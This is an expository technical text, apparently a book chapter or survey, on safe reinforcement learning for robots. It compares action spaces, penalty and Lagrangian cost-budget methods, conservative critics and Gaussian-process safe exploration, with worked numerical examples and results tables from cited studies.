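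A margin in the latent state also does not protect against a danger that the latent state leaves out. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) gives the example of a cooking robot that must avoid both spills and overheating. An ordinary camera can show a spill, but a pan may look the same at a safe temperature and a dangerous one. The paper proposes training the world model with data from additional kinds of sensor, so that it learns to recognise when an image leaves the danger uncertain. To handle errors in predicting failures, the paper adjusts the controller's caution according to how accurate the model's predictions have been.

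## What the controller commands

The set of commands a policy may issue, called its action space, also affects how much harm the policy does while learning, because it determines what a random command does to the machine. On a robot arm, a policy can set the torque (turning force) of each motor directly, or it can issue a target, such as a joint angle, and leave the torques to a low-level controller, a fixed formula that engineers write in advance.

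### From a command to a torque

Aljalbout, Frank and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of the Action Space in Robot Manipulation Learning*, use a joint impedance controller, which computes the torque τ for each joint as

τ = K(q_d − q) + D(q̇_d − q̇)

Here q and q̇ are the measured angle and speed, and q_d and q̇_d are the desired ones. K acts like the stiffness of a spring that pulls the joint towards its target, and D damps the motion. Suppose K is 100 N·m per radian and D is 10 N·m per radian per second. A stationary joint that is 0.1 rad (about 6 degrees) short of a fixed target gets a torque of 10 N·m. If the joint is moving towards the target at 0.5 rad/s, damping reduces the torque to 5 N·m.

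The policy issued 60 commands per second. On the real arm, the low-level controller ran at 1,000 steps per second, so it could correct the motion about 17 times between commands. The common types of command differ in how much they leave to this controller.

| Command | What the policy chooses | What the low-level controller does |
|---|---|---|
| Torque | τ itself | Nothing |
| Joint position | Target angle q_d | Derives q̇_d from successive targets, then computes τ |
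| Joint velocity | Target speed q̇_d | Adds up the speeds to get q_d, then computes τ |
| Cartesian position or velocity | Where the hand should be, or how it should move | Converts this into joint motion, then computes τ |
| Incremental | A change to one of the targets above | Adds the change to the measured value or to the previous target |

Cartesian commands suit tasks that concern the hand's position, but converting them to joint commands can require very fast joint motion when the arm is almost straight. For an arm with two 0.5 m links, pulling the hand straight toward the shoulder at 0.1 m/s requires the elbow to turn at about 0.3 rad/s when it is bent at a right angle, but at 4 rad/s when it is bent by only 0.1 rad.

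### What a random command does

Suppose an untrained policy picks a random number *a* between −1 and 1 for a joint at every step. If *a* sets the joint's absolute target position, −1 is one end of the joint's range and 1 is the other. With a range of 5 rad and 60 steps a second, the target jumps by an average of 1.7 rad per step and can jump the full 5 rad. With the stiffness above, a target 1.7 rad away results in a torque command of 170 N·m.

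An incremental command changes the target by c·a·dt, where dt is the length of a step and c is a speed limit. With c = 1 rad/s and 60 steps per second, the target can move by at most 0.017 rad per step, which changes the spring torque by at most 1.7 N·m.

Exploration is slow when each random increment adds to the previous target, because the increments mostly cancel out. After one second the target has typically moved 0.07 rad, and it takes about three minutes to drift by 1 rad. A learner that has to find a distant goal this way may need many more trials, and each trial carries some risk.

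Limiting the size of each step makes the arm's motion smoother, but it does not keep the system in the safe set. If the policy repeatedly issues a = 1, a hand 0.6 m from the joint moves at 0.6 m/s and reaches a wall 10 cm away in ten steps.

The two kinds of increment produce different torques when something blocks the joint. If the controller adds each increment to the measured angle, the target is never more than 0.017 rad ahead, so the spring torque stays below 1.7 N·m. If it adds each increment to the previous target, the target keeps moving. After one second of a = 1, the target is 1 rad ahead and the spring torque is 100 N·m. A torque that large may be useful for pushing a heavy box but dangerous if the obstacle is a person's hand.

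### Two comparisons from 2019

Early deep reinforcement learning policies for robots often commanded torques, which require the fewest assumptions about the robot. In *A Comparison of Action Spaces for Learning Manipulation Tasks*, Varin, Grossman and Kuindersma (2019) tested whether better low-level controllers reduce the data needed. Their simulated arm learned to hammer a nail, insert a peg and push a block without toppling it. The policy commanded torques, joint targets, joint targets with a correction for the arm's own dynamics, or Cartesian targets that made the hand behave like a mass on a spring.

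Policies that commanded a Cartesian impedance controller learned fastest on every task with both algorithms tested. With PPO, hammering took 110,000 steps to reach the success criterion, against 450,000 with torques. At ten commands per second, that is about 3 hours instead of 12.5. With SAC, another standard algorithm, the torque policy still could not push the block after 5 million steps. These torque policies were trained with gravity either switched off or compensated for, and without either measure, torque control learned none of the tasks. Varin and colleagues describe the torque policies' motions as more aggressive, "with seemingly uncontrolled collisions", but do not count the collisions.

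*Variable Impedance Control in End-Effector Space* (Martín-Martín, Lee and colleagues, 2019) lets the policy choose the stiffness and damping of the hand as well as its target. The arm can then be stiff in the direction of travel and yield in the direction of contact. In simulated table wiping, policies with this action space learned faster and earned more reward than those with the alternatives. Once trained, they pressed with a mean force of 28 N, below the arm's 40 N payload, though peaks could have exceeded that limit. The other policies pressed harder or too lightly to wipe.

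Variable stiffness was not always best. Policies with a fixed medium stiffness learned to open a door faster, because that stiffness happened to suit the door, while policies with a fixed low stiffness could not overcome the door's friction. In free motion, adding a penalty for energy use destabilized the policies that fixed the hand's stiffness at medium or high, while those with variable stiffness used less energy and still completed the path. On a real arm, the wiping policy succeeded in eight of ten trials, and in one of the two failures an abrupt movement triggered the safety stop. Martín-Martín and colleagues penalized excessive force and joint-limit violations during training, but measured force and energy on trained policies.

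### Thirteen action spaces on one arm

Aljalbout and colleagues compared torque commands with targets for joint position, joint velocity, Cartesian position and Cartesian velocity. Each type of target had three versions: absolute, incremental from the measured value ("one-step") and incremental from the previous target ("multi-step"). They trained over 250 policies in simulation to reach a point or push a box, then tried them on a real seven-joint arm.

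Their safety measure, expected constraint violations (ECV), is the share of steps in which a policy breaks at least one of the robot's motion limits, such as those on acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes):

ECV(π) = E[ 1( Σ c(s, a) > 0 ) ]

Each c(s, a) is 1 if the policy π breaks that limit by taking action a in state s, and 0 otherwise. The outer 1(…) equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds, so a step that breaks three limits counts the same as a step that breaks one. The table gives ECV and success rates on the real arm, both in percent.

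| Command | Reaching: success | Reaching: ECV | Pushing: success | Pushing: ECV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint position | 6 | 100 | 4 | 100 |
| – one-step | 86 | 14 | 48 | 98 |
| – multi-step | 69 | 0 | 36 | 3 |
| Joint velocity | 100 | 0 | 90 | 66 |
| – one-step | 97 | 13 | 88 | 75 |
| – multi-step | 93 | 37 | 96 | 55 |
| Torque | 64 | 22 | Not run | 89 |
| Cartesian position | 25 | 26 | 57 | 92 |
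| – one-step | 44 | 21 | 55 | 35 |
| – multi-step | 68 | 13 | 73 | 99 |
| Cartesian velocity | 43 | 12 | 73 | 93 |
| – one-step | 24 | 17 | 61 | 99 |
| – multi-step | 58 | 4 | 74 | 6 |

Policies that commanded absolute joint positions broke a limit at every step. In simulation they reached the target every time, because nothing there enforced the limits. On the real arm, a filter and a rate limiter smoothed the commands. This prevented damage, but the arm no longer responded to commands as it had in training, and the success rate fell to 6%.

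Joint velocity and its variants transferred best to the real arm. The paper also reports that they had the lowest average ECV on both tasks, but its table supports this only weakly. In reaching, the three joint-velocity versions average 17%, against 11% for Cartesian velocity. In pushing, their average is lower, at 65% against 66%. Multi-step joint positions had the lowest ECV on both tasks, but policies using them learned worst in simulation and often failed on the real arm.

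Aljalbout and colleagues could not produce a torque policy for pushing that was safe to run near the table, even after adding penalties and raising the control frequency.

These figures are for finished policies, and the real-arm results cover the best three of every five. Finding good settings before the final runs took more than 20,000 policies in simulation and more than 1,500 tests on the real arm, so the 250 final runs account for little of the data used.

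### Why a rate limiter can spoil learning

The real arm needed a rate limiter, which caps how fast a target can change. When Aljalbout and colleagues also used one for training in the simulator, learning "deteriorated massively". They attribute this to a loss of the Markov property, on which MDPs rely.

Suppose the limiter lets a target move by at most 0.017 rad per step. The joint is at 0 and the policy commands 0.5. If the last target was 0.1, the limiter sends 0.117 and the spring pulls the joint forwards. If the last target was −0.1, it sends −0.083 and the spring pulls the joint backwards. The policy observes only the joint's angle and speed, so the same command can have opposite effects under identical observations.

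The learner could tell these cases apart if its observations included the limiter's last output. A safety filter whose output depends only on the current state and command does not create the problem, because the same state and command always give the same output.

The explanation is plausible, but a policy can sometimes learn even when its commands depend on a previous target it does not observe. Multi-step increments also have this dependence. Policies that used them to command joint positions learned worst of all, which fits the explanation, but multi-step increments of joint velocity were among the best joint commands in simulation.

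### Joint velocities and a camera

In June 2026, Azimi, Farrahi and colleagues repeated part of this comparison with a camera on the robot's wrist (*Benchmarking Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning for Vision-based Robotic Manipulation*). They trained policies in simulation to pick up or push a block, using joint velocities, joint increments, or one of two Cartesian commands. In simulation, policies using each of the four commands picked up the block in at least 98% of attempts. The table shows the results on a real arm, with medians for everything except success.

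| Command | Picking: success | Picking: jerk (m/s³) | Pushing: distance (m) | Pushing: collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint velocity | 100% | 16.0 | 0.405 | 8 |
| Joint increment | 100% | 52.6 | 0.104 | 0 |
| Cartesian increment | 42% | 26.9 | 0.050 | 0 |
| Cartesian velocity | 0% | 24.6 | 0.000 | 2.5 |

Joint velocity commands gave the best overall success and smoothness, but they caused the most collisions in pushing, mainly by hitting the block's edges hard. Azimi and colleagues had reduced the stiffness of the controller that handled joint increments, so contacts were gentler with those commands. The success rates come from 12 picking trials per command type, and 12 successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of up to 22%.

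Part of the smoothness may also come from a lower speed limit. For picking on the real arm, the researchers cut the maximum joint-velocity command to 0.2 rad/s, a fifth of its value in simulation. Joint-increment commands could still be as large as 0.06 rad every 40 milliseconds, or 1.5 rad/s.

Unlike the earlier comparisons, this one recorded floor collisions and jerk throughout simulated training. Controllers that commanded joint velocity had the fewest floor collisions at the end of training and the least jerk. Azimi and colleagues suggest this is because a joint's position is the sum of many velocity commands, which evens out random fluctuations, while a fluctuating position target immediately changes the torque. The collision ranking applies only to the end of training, so it does not establish which command caused the fewest collisions in total.

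The advantage of incremental commands varies by setting. Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Action Space Design for Robotic Manipulation Policies*, trained more than 500 policies to imitate human demonstrations and tested them in more than 13,000 runs on real robots. Incremental commands consistently beat absolute ones. On one arm, switching from absolute to incremental joint commands raised the average score from 77 to 88 for one type of policy and from 85 to 96 for another.

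The results depended on the position from which each increment was measured. These policies plan a series of k commands at once. If each increment starts from the previous planned position, an early error shifts all the later positions, and the total error can grow to about (2k + 1)/π times the original, or about 32 times for 50 commands. Measuring every increment from the robot's position at the start of the series avoids this growth. These results concern performance rather than safe learning, because imitation involves no random exploration. For robot hands trained by reinforcement learning, *EigenDEXplore* (2026) found that increments matched absolute targets in one training set-up and fell well behind in another.

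### Torque control for legged robots

Studies of walking robots report more favourable results for torque control. A walking robot's feet repeatedly strike the ground, often slightly earlier or later than expected. A stiff position controller responds to an unexpected contact by pushing harder towards its target, while a torque policy has no such built-in reaction.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Torque Control for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, trained a four-legged robot in simulation with position commands and with torque commands. The torque policy learned more slowly at first but ended with a higher reward. Position commands have an early advantage because they can start as small changes to a standing pose, so even an untrained robot stays up for a while. No fixed set of torques keeps the robot up in every situation. In a test with a series of downward kicks, the real robot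 fell after the second kick under the position policy but stayed up through three under the torque policy, the third being the hardest.

In *Torque-based Deep Reinforcement Learning for Task-and-Robot Agnostic Learning on Bipedal Robots*, Kim, Berseth and colleagues (2023) removed most of torque policies' early disadvantage. They first used 200,000 simulator samples to train a policy to produce the torques that hold up a 100 kg humanoid. The policy then learned squatting and walking at least about as quickly as a position policy did. The position policy's feet struck the ground with about 1,800 N on the real robot but less than 1,400 N in simulation, while the torque policy's impact forces were similar in both.

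Much of the difference between torque and position policies seems to come from stiffness rather than the type of command. In simulation, Kim and colleagues put an unexpected 1 cm obstacle in the robot's way and tested 25 walking speeds. The torque policy never fell, and neither did a position policy with 1/128 of the robot's usual stiffness. A position policy with 1/8 of the usual stiffness fell 10 times.

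Stiffness also affects exploration. A random change of 0.05 rad in a position target adds 5 N·m of torque if K is 100, but only 2.5 N·m if K is 50. In Kim and colleagues' walking experiments, the robot did not learn to walk at the usual stiffness with any amount of randomness they tried. At half the stiffness it did, but only with the smaller random changes. Raising the stiffness for accuracy therefore also makes exploration rougher, unless the random changes are reduced to match.

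Another way to reduce torques early in training is to cap them and raise the cap as the policy improves. *SATA* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) does this for a four-legged robot in simulation. It also blends each command with the previous one and reduces the torque as a joint speeds up in the commanded direction. The policy observes the current torque and a measure of how hard each motor has been working, so it has information about the smoothing that the rate-limited arm lacked. The gradual cap should reduce the damage from early random commands, but the published demonstrations of safety, such as pushing the robot or moving its legs by hand, use trained policies. Chen and colleagues' kicks and Kim and colleagues' falls also tested trained policies, so neither study shows which type of command is safer during learning.

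### Skills learned from past data

The commands can also be learned from data. A model trained on recordings of a robot at work can turn a short list of numbers, z, into a motor command that resembles what the robot did in similar situations. A new policy then chooses z instead of the motor command, so even its random choices tend to produce purposeful movements.

Recordings of safe behaviour alone do not make such an action space safe. A model that has never seen an unsafe action may still rate it as likely, because models of this kind are unreliable on unfamiliar data. Slack, Chow and colleagues (2022), in *SAFER*, therefore train on both safe and unsafe examples. Their model maximises

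log p(a_safe | s, c) − λ log p(a_unsafe | s, c)

where p is the probability the model gives to an action, s is the current camera image and λ sets the weight on unsafe examples. The variable c summarises recent images, which may show hazards that the current one does not. A further term keeps c from varying too freely. Likely actions correspond to values of z near zero, so SAFER also restricts z to a range around zero. Slack and colleagues set this range so that at most 15% of the recorded actions inside it were unsafe.

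SAFER was tested on simulated tasks in which an arm must lift an object out of a container without touching the sides. Each step with contact counts as a violation. The table shows the average number of violations during 50,000 steps of training for SAFER, for ordinary SAC without learned skills, and for PARROT, a method that learns skills only from safe, successful recordings.

| Task | SAC | PARROT | SAFER | Success rate with SAFER |
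|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,045 | 6,332 | 610 | 21% |
| 2 | 876 | 307 | 51 | 87% |
| 3 | 1,055 | 13 | 10 | 89% |
| 4 | 2,736 | 541 | 455 | 28% |
| 5 | 2,188 | 2,414 | 1,707 | 54% |
| 6 | 756 | 932 | 7 | 83% |

Over all six tasks, SAFER violated the constraint in about 0.9% of steps during training, compared with 3.2% for SAC and 3.5% for PARROT. The new policy learned only from whether it completed the task, with no penalty for touching the container, so the reduction comes from the action space. On the first task, PARROT's skills tripled the number of violations compared with having no skills. SAFER's lead over PARROT on tasks 3 and 4 is well within the variation between runs.

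Slack and colleagues also prove that some range of z contains only safe actions. The proof assumes that every state has a safe action and that the model assigns every safe action a much higher likelihood than every unsafe one, so it assumes most of what a user would want to establish. In practice, tightening the range too far reduced violations but stopped the arm from completing the task.

SAFER's results depend on a large set of labelled recordings. A scripted controller with added random movements supplied a million steps from similar tasks, 20 times as many as each new policy used, and the simulator labelled every step safe or unsafe. The table does not count the touches in those recordings. On a real arm, those touches would add to the harm unless the recordings already existed. Slack and colleagues acknowledge that the method may not learn constraints that carry over to new tasks without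 existing or simulated unsafe examples.

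## Penalties and cost budgets

Designers can also leave a robot's commands as they are and change what the learner tries to maximise. The simplest change is to subtract a penalty for violations, so that the learner maximises reward minus λ times cost, where λ is a weight the designer chooses in advance.

### How large a penalty?

Suppose a robot can cross a room straight through a hazard zone, for a reward of 100 and a cost of 50, or go around most of the zone, for a reward of 60 and a cost of 10. It can also stand still, for no reward and no cost. With a penalty of λ per unit of cost, the direct route scores 100 − 50λ, the detour scores 60 − 10λ, and standing still scores 0, so the detour is best for any λ between 1 and 6.

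That range applies only to a robot that has mastered both routes. Early in training, an attempt might earn a reward of 10 and incur a cost of 30. With λ = 2, such an attempt scores −50, so the robot may learn to stand still before it finds the detour. With λ = 0.3, the attempt scores 1, which makes it barely worth trying, but the robot will later prefer the direct route, so no fixed weight suits both stages of training.

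In *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017), a simulated four-legged robot earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower safe area. With a penalty weight of 1, it incurred very high constraint costs, and with a weight of 5, it never learned to earn reward.

Beltran-Hernandez, Petit and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Force Control for Contact-rich Manipulation Tasks with Rigid Position-controlled Robots*, counted collisions during training with and without a collision penalty. A simulated arm learned to push a peg into a hole with 1 mm of clearance. Exceeding a force limit counted as a collision and ended the episode. In the penalised version, it also subtracted 10 from the reward. The researchers trained each of eight controllers three times for 50,000 steps. The controllers differed in how many of their settings the policy could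 adjust.

The penalty cut the average number of collisions per run by 53% for one controller (from 392 to 183) but by only 1% for another (from 457 to 451), the largest and smallest reductions of the eight. The paper reports the first as 115% because it divides by the smaller number. Both versions of the reward already favoured low contact forces, so the comparison measures only the effect of the extra 10 points. Early endings also allowed more episodes in the same number of steps, which probably widened the gap.

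With the penalty on, the two best controllers averaged 34 and 45 collisions per session while learning to fit a ring onto a bolt with a real arm. A session had about 17 minutes of motion, so 45 collisions is about one every 22 seconds. There were no sessions on the real arm without the penalty for comparison.

### A weight that follows the cost

The Lagrangian method adjusts λ during training. Let J_R(π) and J_C(π) be the expected reward and cost per episode of a policy π, and d the cost budget. The Lagrangian is

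L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ (J_C(π) − d)

If a policy is over budget, raising λ can push L as low as one likes. If it is within budget, the lowest value of L is J_R(π), at λ = 0. The best policy within the budget is therefore the one for which this lowest value is highest. To find it, the algorithm uses primal-dual updates, as Liu and colleagues' does: it improves the policy for the current λ, then moves λ in the direction that lowers L. The slope of L with respect to λ is −(J_C − d), which gives the update

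λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d))

where η is a step size. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes λ as "a learned price of constraint violation".

Suppose the budget d is 25, the step size η is 0.01, the multiplier λ starts at 0 and the policy's cost is 75 per episode. At that cost, each update adds 0.01 × (75 − 25) = 0.5 to λ. Suppose also that staying within the budget gives a higher penalized return only when λ is at least 2. Each policy update then lowers the cost by 10 when λ is at least 2, and raises it by 10, up to 75, when λ is below 2.

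| Update | Cost per episode | λ after the update |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 75 | 2.00 |
| 6 | 55 | 2.70 |
| 9 | 25 | 3.00 |
| 12 | 0 | 2.45 |
| 14 | 0 | 1.95 |
| 17 | 30 | 1.80 |
| 19 | 50 | 2.20 |

The policy is over budget for the first eight updates. λ keeps rising while the cost falls, and overshoots to 3. The cost then drops to zero, where the robot may be doing nothing useful. By update 17 the policy is over budget again, and in this simple model the cost keeps oscillating between 0 and 50.

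λ starts at zero and grows by η times each excess, so the excesses must add up to at least 2/0.01 = 200 before λ reaches 2. If each update averages 50 episodes, that is 10,000 units of cost above the budget. Raising η to 0.1 cuts these totals to a tenth, but the first update then raises λ from zero to 5.

When Achiam and colleagues started λ at a high value of 1,000 on two simple tasks, the policies stayed within budget but could lose much of their reward. They add that λ may have fallen by the time the robot learns something new and dangerous. In their circle task, the Lagrangian learner was roughly within budget until about iteration 350, when it learned to run and its cost rose sharply.

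### Damping the swings

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, noticed that the ordinary update is what control engineers call integral control, since λ depends on the accumulated error. Integral control on its own tends to overshoot. They added two terms to make a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller:

λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D ∂)

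Here Δ is the current excess J_C − d, I is the running sum of the excesses, which is kept from falling below zero, and ∂ is the rise in cost since the last update, or zero if the cost fell. The designer sets the three gains K. With K_I = 0.01, K_P = 0.03 and K_D = 0, λ in the example reaches 2 after one update, so the cost starts falling immediately and eventually swings between 15 and 35 instead of 0 and 50. A positive K_D would also raise λ whenever the cost was climbing, even if the cost was still within the budget.

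Damping doesn't prevent the initial excess cost. When the cost settles at the budget, Δ and ∂ are both zero and λ comes entirely from the running sum, so the excesses must still add up to 200.

Stooke and colleagues tested the method on four Safety Gym tasks. Adding the proportional term reduced total violation over a wide range of K_I. Without it, a high K_I also suppressed the swings in cost, but λ jumped between extremes and the robot earned less reward. Others have had less success. In the appendix to *Sauté RL*, Sootla and colleagues found no significant difference between PID and ordinary Lagrangian methods, even after considerable tuning. In *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026), the violation rate on a box-pushing task was 51% with K_D = 1 and 99.8% with K_D = 0.001.

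An augmented Lagrangian has a similar effect to the proportional term. It adds a penalty that grows with the square of the excess, so it responds before λ increases much. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies this method to a neural network that sets a separate λ for each state, because delayed responses had made training unstable.

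### Limiting each policy update

Constrained policy optimization (CPO), the method that Achiam and colleagues proposed, tries to keep every intermediate policy within budget. At each update it considers only policies close to the current one, π_k, and chooses the one with the highest predicted reward that satisfies

J_C(π_k) + E[A_C(s, a)]/(1 − γ) ≤ d

The cost advantage A_C(s, a) is how much more cost action a leads to in state s than the current policy's average. "Close" means that the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies is at most δ. This limit matters because the prediction uses states that the old policy visited, and a very different policy would visit others. CPO recalculates λ at each update, so λ doesn't have to climb slowly. If no nearby policy meets the budget, CPO takes a step aimed only at reducing cost.

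Starting from a policy within budget, the cost after an ideal update of this kind is at most

d + √(2δ) γε/(1 − γ)²

where ε is the largest average cost advantage of the new policy in any state. With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the bound is about 140 above the budget. If no step costs more than 1, however, the discounted total can never exceed 100, so the bound rules out nothing. Bringing it within 1 unit of the budget would require a δ about 20,000 times smaller. Achiam and colleagues acknowledge that steps small enough for a full guarantee would be impractical.

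CPO did better in their experiments than the bound suggests. It held the cost close to the limit on every task, while the Lagrangian method often over- or under-corrected. But CPO dropped the pen thousands of times in Mani and colleagues' tests, so small updates don't make early training safe.

FOCOPS, from Zhang, Vuong and Ross (2020), in *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, has the same worst-case bound but needs less computation. It first writes down an ideal new policy,

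π*(a|s) ∝ π_k(a|s) exp[(A(s, a) − νA_C(s, a))/β]

which makes actions more likely if they bring extra reward A and less likely if they bring extra cost. The constant β sets how sharply the probabilities change. FOCOPS then trains the policy network to imitate π*. The weight ν still follows the Lagrangian update, so it can lag in the same way.

*Embedding Safety into RL* (Milosevic, Müller and Scherf, 2024) changes the measure of closeness between policies so that the region around a safe policy contains only safe policies. If a policy becomes unsafe anyway, the method switches to reducing cost, according to *CSPO* (2026).

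### Doing without a learned weight

P3O, from Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, replaces λ with a penalty that applies only above the budget:

κ × max(0, predicted cost − d)

The penalised problem has the same solution as the constrained one if κ is at least as large as the final λ would have been. In the worked example, any κ of 2 or more would make the cost fall from the first update. The total excess before the cost reached the budget would be 150 instead of 300. But the designer doesn't know the required κ, and too large a value magnifies errors in the predicted cost.

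P3O's penalty is zero below the budget, so nothing slows a learner down as it approaches the budget. This may partly explain why P3O had the highest violation during training on most *CRAX* tasks. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a smooth penalty that becomes a small bonus below the budget. In its simplest form, the bonus is 0.63 at 1 unit under budget and 0.99 at 5 units under, so a learner gains little by staying far below the budget.

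*CRPO* (Xu, Lang and Lan, 2020) uses no penalty. Before each update, the algorithm estimates the current policy's cost. If the estimate is within the budget plus a small tolerance, the update improves reward. Otherwise it reduces cost. The algorithm switches immediately in both directions, whereas a Lagrangian learner keeps sacrificing reward until λ has come back down. Xu and colleagues prove that after T updates, the returned policy's excess cost is at most proportional to 1/√T. The algorithm picks that policy at random from those whose estimated cost was within that limit, so the result does not cover the policies it discarded during training.

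### Why cost estimates come out too low

All of these methods rely on an estimate of future cost, usually from a neural network called a critic. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) compared the critics' estimates with average costs over 1,000 episodes. For both CPO and the PID Lagrangian method, the estimates were consistently too low during training.

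The cause is a selection effect. Suppose two actions each have a true cost of 20, and each estimate is equally likely to be 5 too high or 5 too low. A learner that picks the lower estimate gets 15 three times out of four and 25 otherwise, an average of 17.5. With ten such actions, the lowest estimate is almost always 15. The critic then uses these low values to estimate the cost of earlier states, so the error spreads.

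*Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) points out that underestimation matters more for cost than for reward. If every reward estimate is 10 too low, the best action still ranks first, but if every cost estimate is 10 too low, a policy with a true cost of 30 appears to meet a budget of 25. To correct for this, the paper trains several critics and uses their average plus a multiple of their disagreement as the cost estimate.

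Gao and colleagues instead store the unsafe states the learner has visited and add an extra cost to states that resemble them. They adjust this extra cost according to how far off the estimates are. The method greatly reduced violations during training and earned about the same reward as the alternatives. However, its memory starts empty, so it can't prevent the first visits to unsafe states.

### Rejecting actions that look dangerous

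In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) train a critic to overestimate danger. It predicts the probability of a catastrophic failure, such as a fall, and learns only from a signal that is 1 on failure and 0 otherwise. Besides fitting the data, training raises the estimates for actions the current policy would choose and lowers them for actions already in the data. The critic therefore rates untried actions as more dangerous than it would from the data alone.

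Before each step, the software draws an action from the policy and runs it only if its estimated risk is below a threshold. Otherwise it draws again, up to 100 times. If no action passes, it runs the one with the lowest estimated risk. The threshold is (1 − γ)(χ − V), where χ is the acceptable failure rate per episode and V is the failure rate in the previous round of training. With γ = 0.99, χ = 0.03 and V = 0.01, the threshold is 0.0002. If failures reach the acceptable rate, the threshold drops to zero.

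In five simulated tasks, including pushing a block without toppling it and walking without falling, the method cut failure rates by up to half compared with earlier methods. With χ set to zero, it still had "quite a few failures" early in training, because an untrained critic can't detect danger. Failures dropped below the chosen limit after about 500 episodes. The walking robot started with a controller that could already keep it standing.

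### Reusing stored data

PPO, CPO, P3O and FOCOPS are on-policy methods, so each update uses data from the current policy and then discards it. If each of 500 updates needs 20,000 new steps, training takes 10 million steps. Off-policy methods such as SAC store past steps and reuse them many times, so they usually need far fewer new steps.

Reusing stored data saves samples but makes the cost estimate less reliable. The data come from older policies and may not cover what the current policy does, so underestimates can go uncorrected for longer. Off-policy learners also often explore with a different policy from the one they are training, so a budget on the trained policy does not limit the cost of exploring.

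*Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) addresses both problems with an algorithm called COX-Q. It discards the lowest of its critics' cost predictions, which raises the cost estimate. When it explores, it shifts the policy's usual action towards one that might earn more reward, but shortens the shift if the estimated cost would exceed the budget. For example, if the estimate is 8, the budget is 10 and the full shift would add 4, COX-Q makes half the shift. It also shortens shifts when recent measured costs are too high.

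COX-Q learned from few samples and controlled the cost incurred during data collection in simulated locomotion, navigation and driving. Its designers warn that this control is ineffective early in training, when the critics have too little data for reliable estimates.

### Learning a constraint by breaking it

The main objection to penalties and budgets is that the learner usually has to violate a constraint to learn it. Bharadhwaj and colleagues acknowledge this about their own method when it starts without recorded data. The methods from 2025 and 2026 reduce early violations, but none removes the need to learn from them.

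A penalty also leaves the final choice of action to the policy. In *Learning When to Act* (2026), a policy chooses how long to wait between control updates, and a check predicts whether the wait will cause a violation. There were no violations when the check could override the policy. When the check only added a Lagrangian penalty, the violation rate on a simulated quadrotor was 35% for the best saved version of the policy and 59% for the final version.

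These methods need only a cost signal, not a model of the system or a known safe policy, so they suit training in a simulator. On a real robot, data from past accidents can help prevent new ones. Bharadhwaj and colleagues' method can start with recorded data, so its critic may already be trained on failures before the robot's first trial.

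## Exploring within the error bounds of a learned model

A learned model with an error bound can rule out some dangerous trials before they are run, whereas a cost signal registers a danger only after the learner has encountered it. The software predicts the result of a trial, subtracts an allowance for the model's uncertainty, and runs the trial only if the result still looks safe.

### A prediction and its standard deviation

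Suppose an engineer is tuning a drone's controller. Each setting x has a score f(x) for how well the drone flies, and a score below a threshold h means the drone may crash. A test flight gives a noisy measurement of f at one setting.

A Gaussian process predicts the score at settings that nobody has tried. It treats the scores as jointly normally distributed, with a kernel k(x, x′) that states how closely the scores at x and x′ are related. A common kernel is exp(−(x − x′)²/(2ℓ²)), which is 1 for identical settings and almost 0 for settings several length scales ℓ apart. After measurements y, the prediction μ and standard deviation σ at setting x are

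μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ y

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ k(x)

Here k(x) lists the kernel values between x and each tested setting, K holds the kernel values among the tested settings, s² is the variance of the measurement noise and I is the identity matrix. With one noise-free measurement, σ is about 0.1 at a distance of 0.1ℓ from the tested setting, 0.2 at 0.2ℓ and 0.8 at the full length scale ℓ.

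The simplest safety rule admits a trial only if

μ(x) − βσ(x) ≥ h

where β sets the degree of caution. Take h = 0 and β = 2. A setting with a mean of 0.6 and a deviation of 0.2 has a lower bound of 0.2, so the rule admits it. A setting with a mean of 0.3 and the same deviation has a lower bound of −0.1, so the rule refuses it. Suppose the engineer then tests a safe setting only 0.1ℓ away from the second one, which cuts its deviation to 0.1 and leaves its mean at 0.3. Its lower bound rises to 0.1, and the drone may fly with it.

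### Enlarging the safe set one trial at a time

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) turned this idea into an algorithm called SafeOpt, which looks for the highest-scoring controller setting without ever testing one that scores below h. Its "safe set" contains controller settings rather than physical states.

1. The engineer supplies at least one setting known to be safe.
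2. For every setting, the software computes an interval from μ − βσ to μ + βσ and keeps only the part that agrees with all earlier intervals. Call its ends l(x) and u(x).
3. It adds a setting x′ to the safe set if some setting x already in the set satisfies l(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h. Here d is the distance between the settings and L is the Lipschitz constant, the fastest rate at which the score can change.
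4. It marks the safe settings that could expand the set. These are the ones that would certify a new setting if their true score were as high as u(x).
5. It marks the safe settings that could be the best, meaning those whose u(x) is at least as high as the highest l of any safe setting.
6. It tests the marked setting with the widest interval, then returns to step 2.

Suppose L = 2, h = 0, and a gain of 1.0 has a score between 0.5 and 0.9. The lower end certifies gains up to 1.25 as safe. A true score of 0.9 would certify gains up to 1.45, so a gain of 1.0 is a candidate for expansion. SafeOpt may test it even if another gain is known to score at least 1.0, because the best gain may lie beyond 1.25. Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with a simpler method that always tests the most promising safe setting. On random test functions, the simpler method sometimes got stuck because it never examined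 low-scoring settings at the edge of the safe set.

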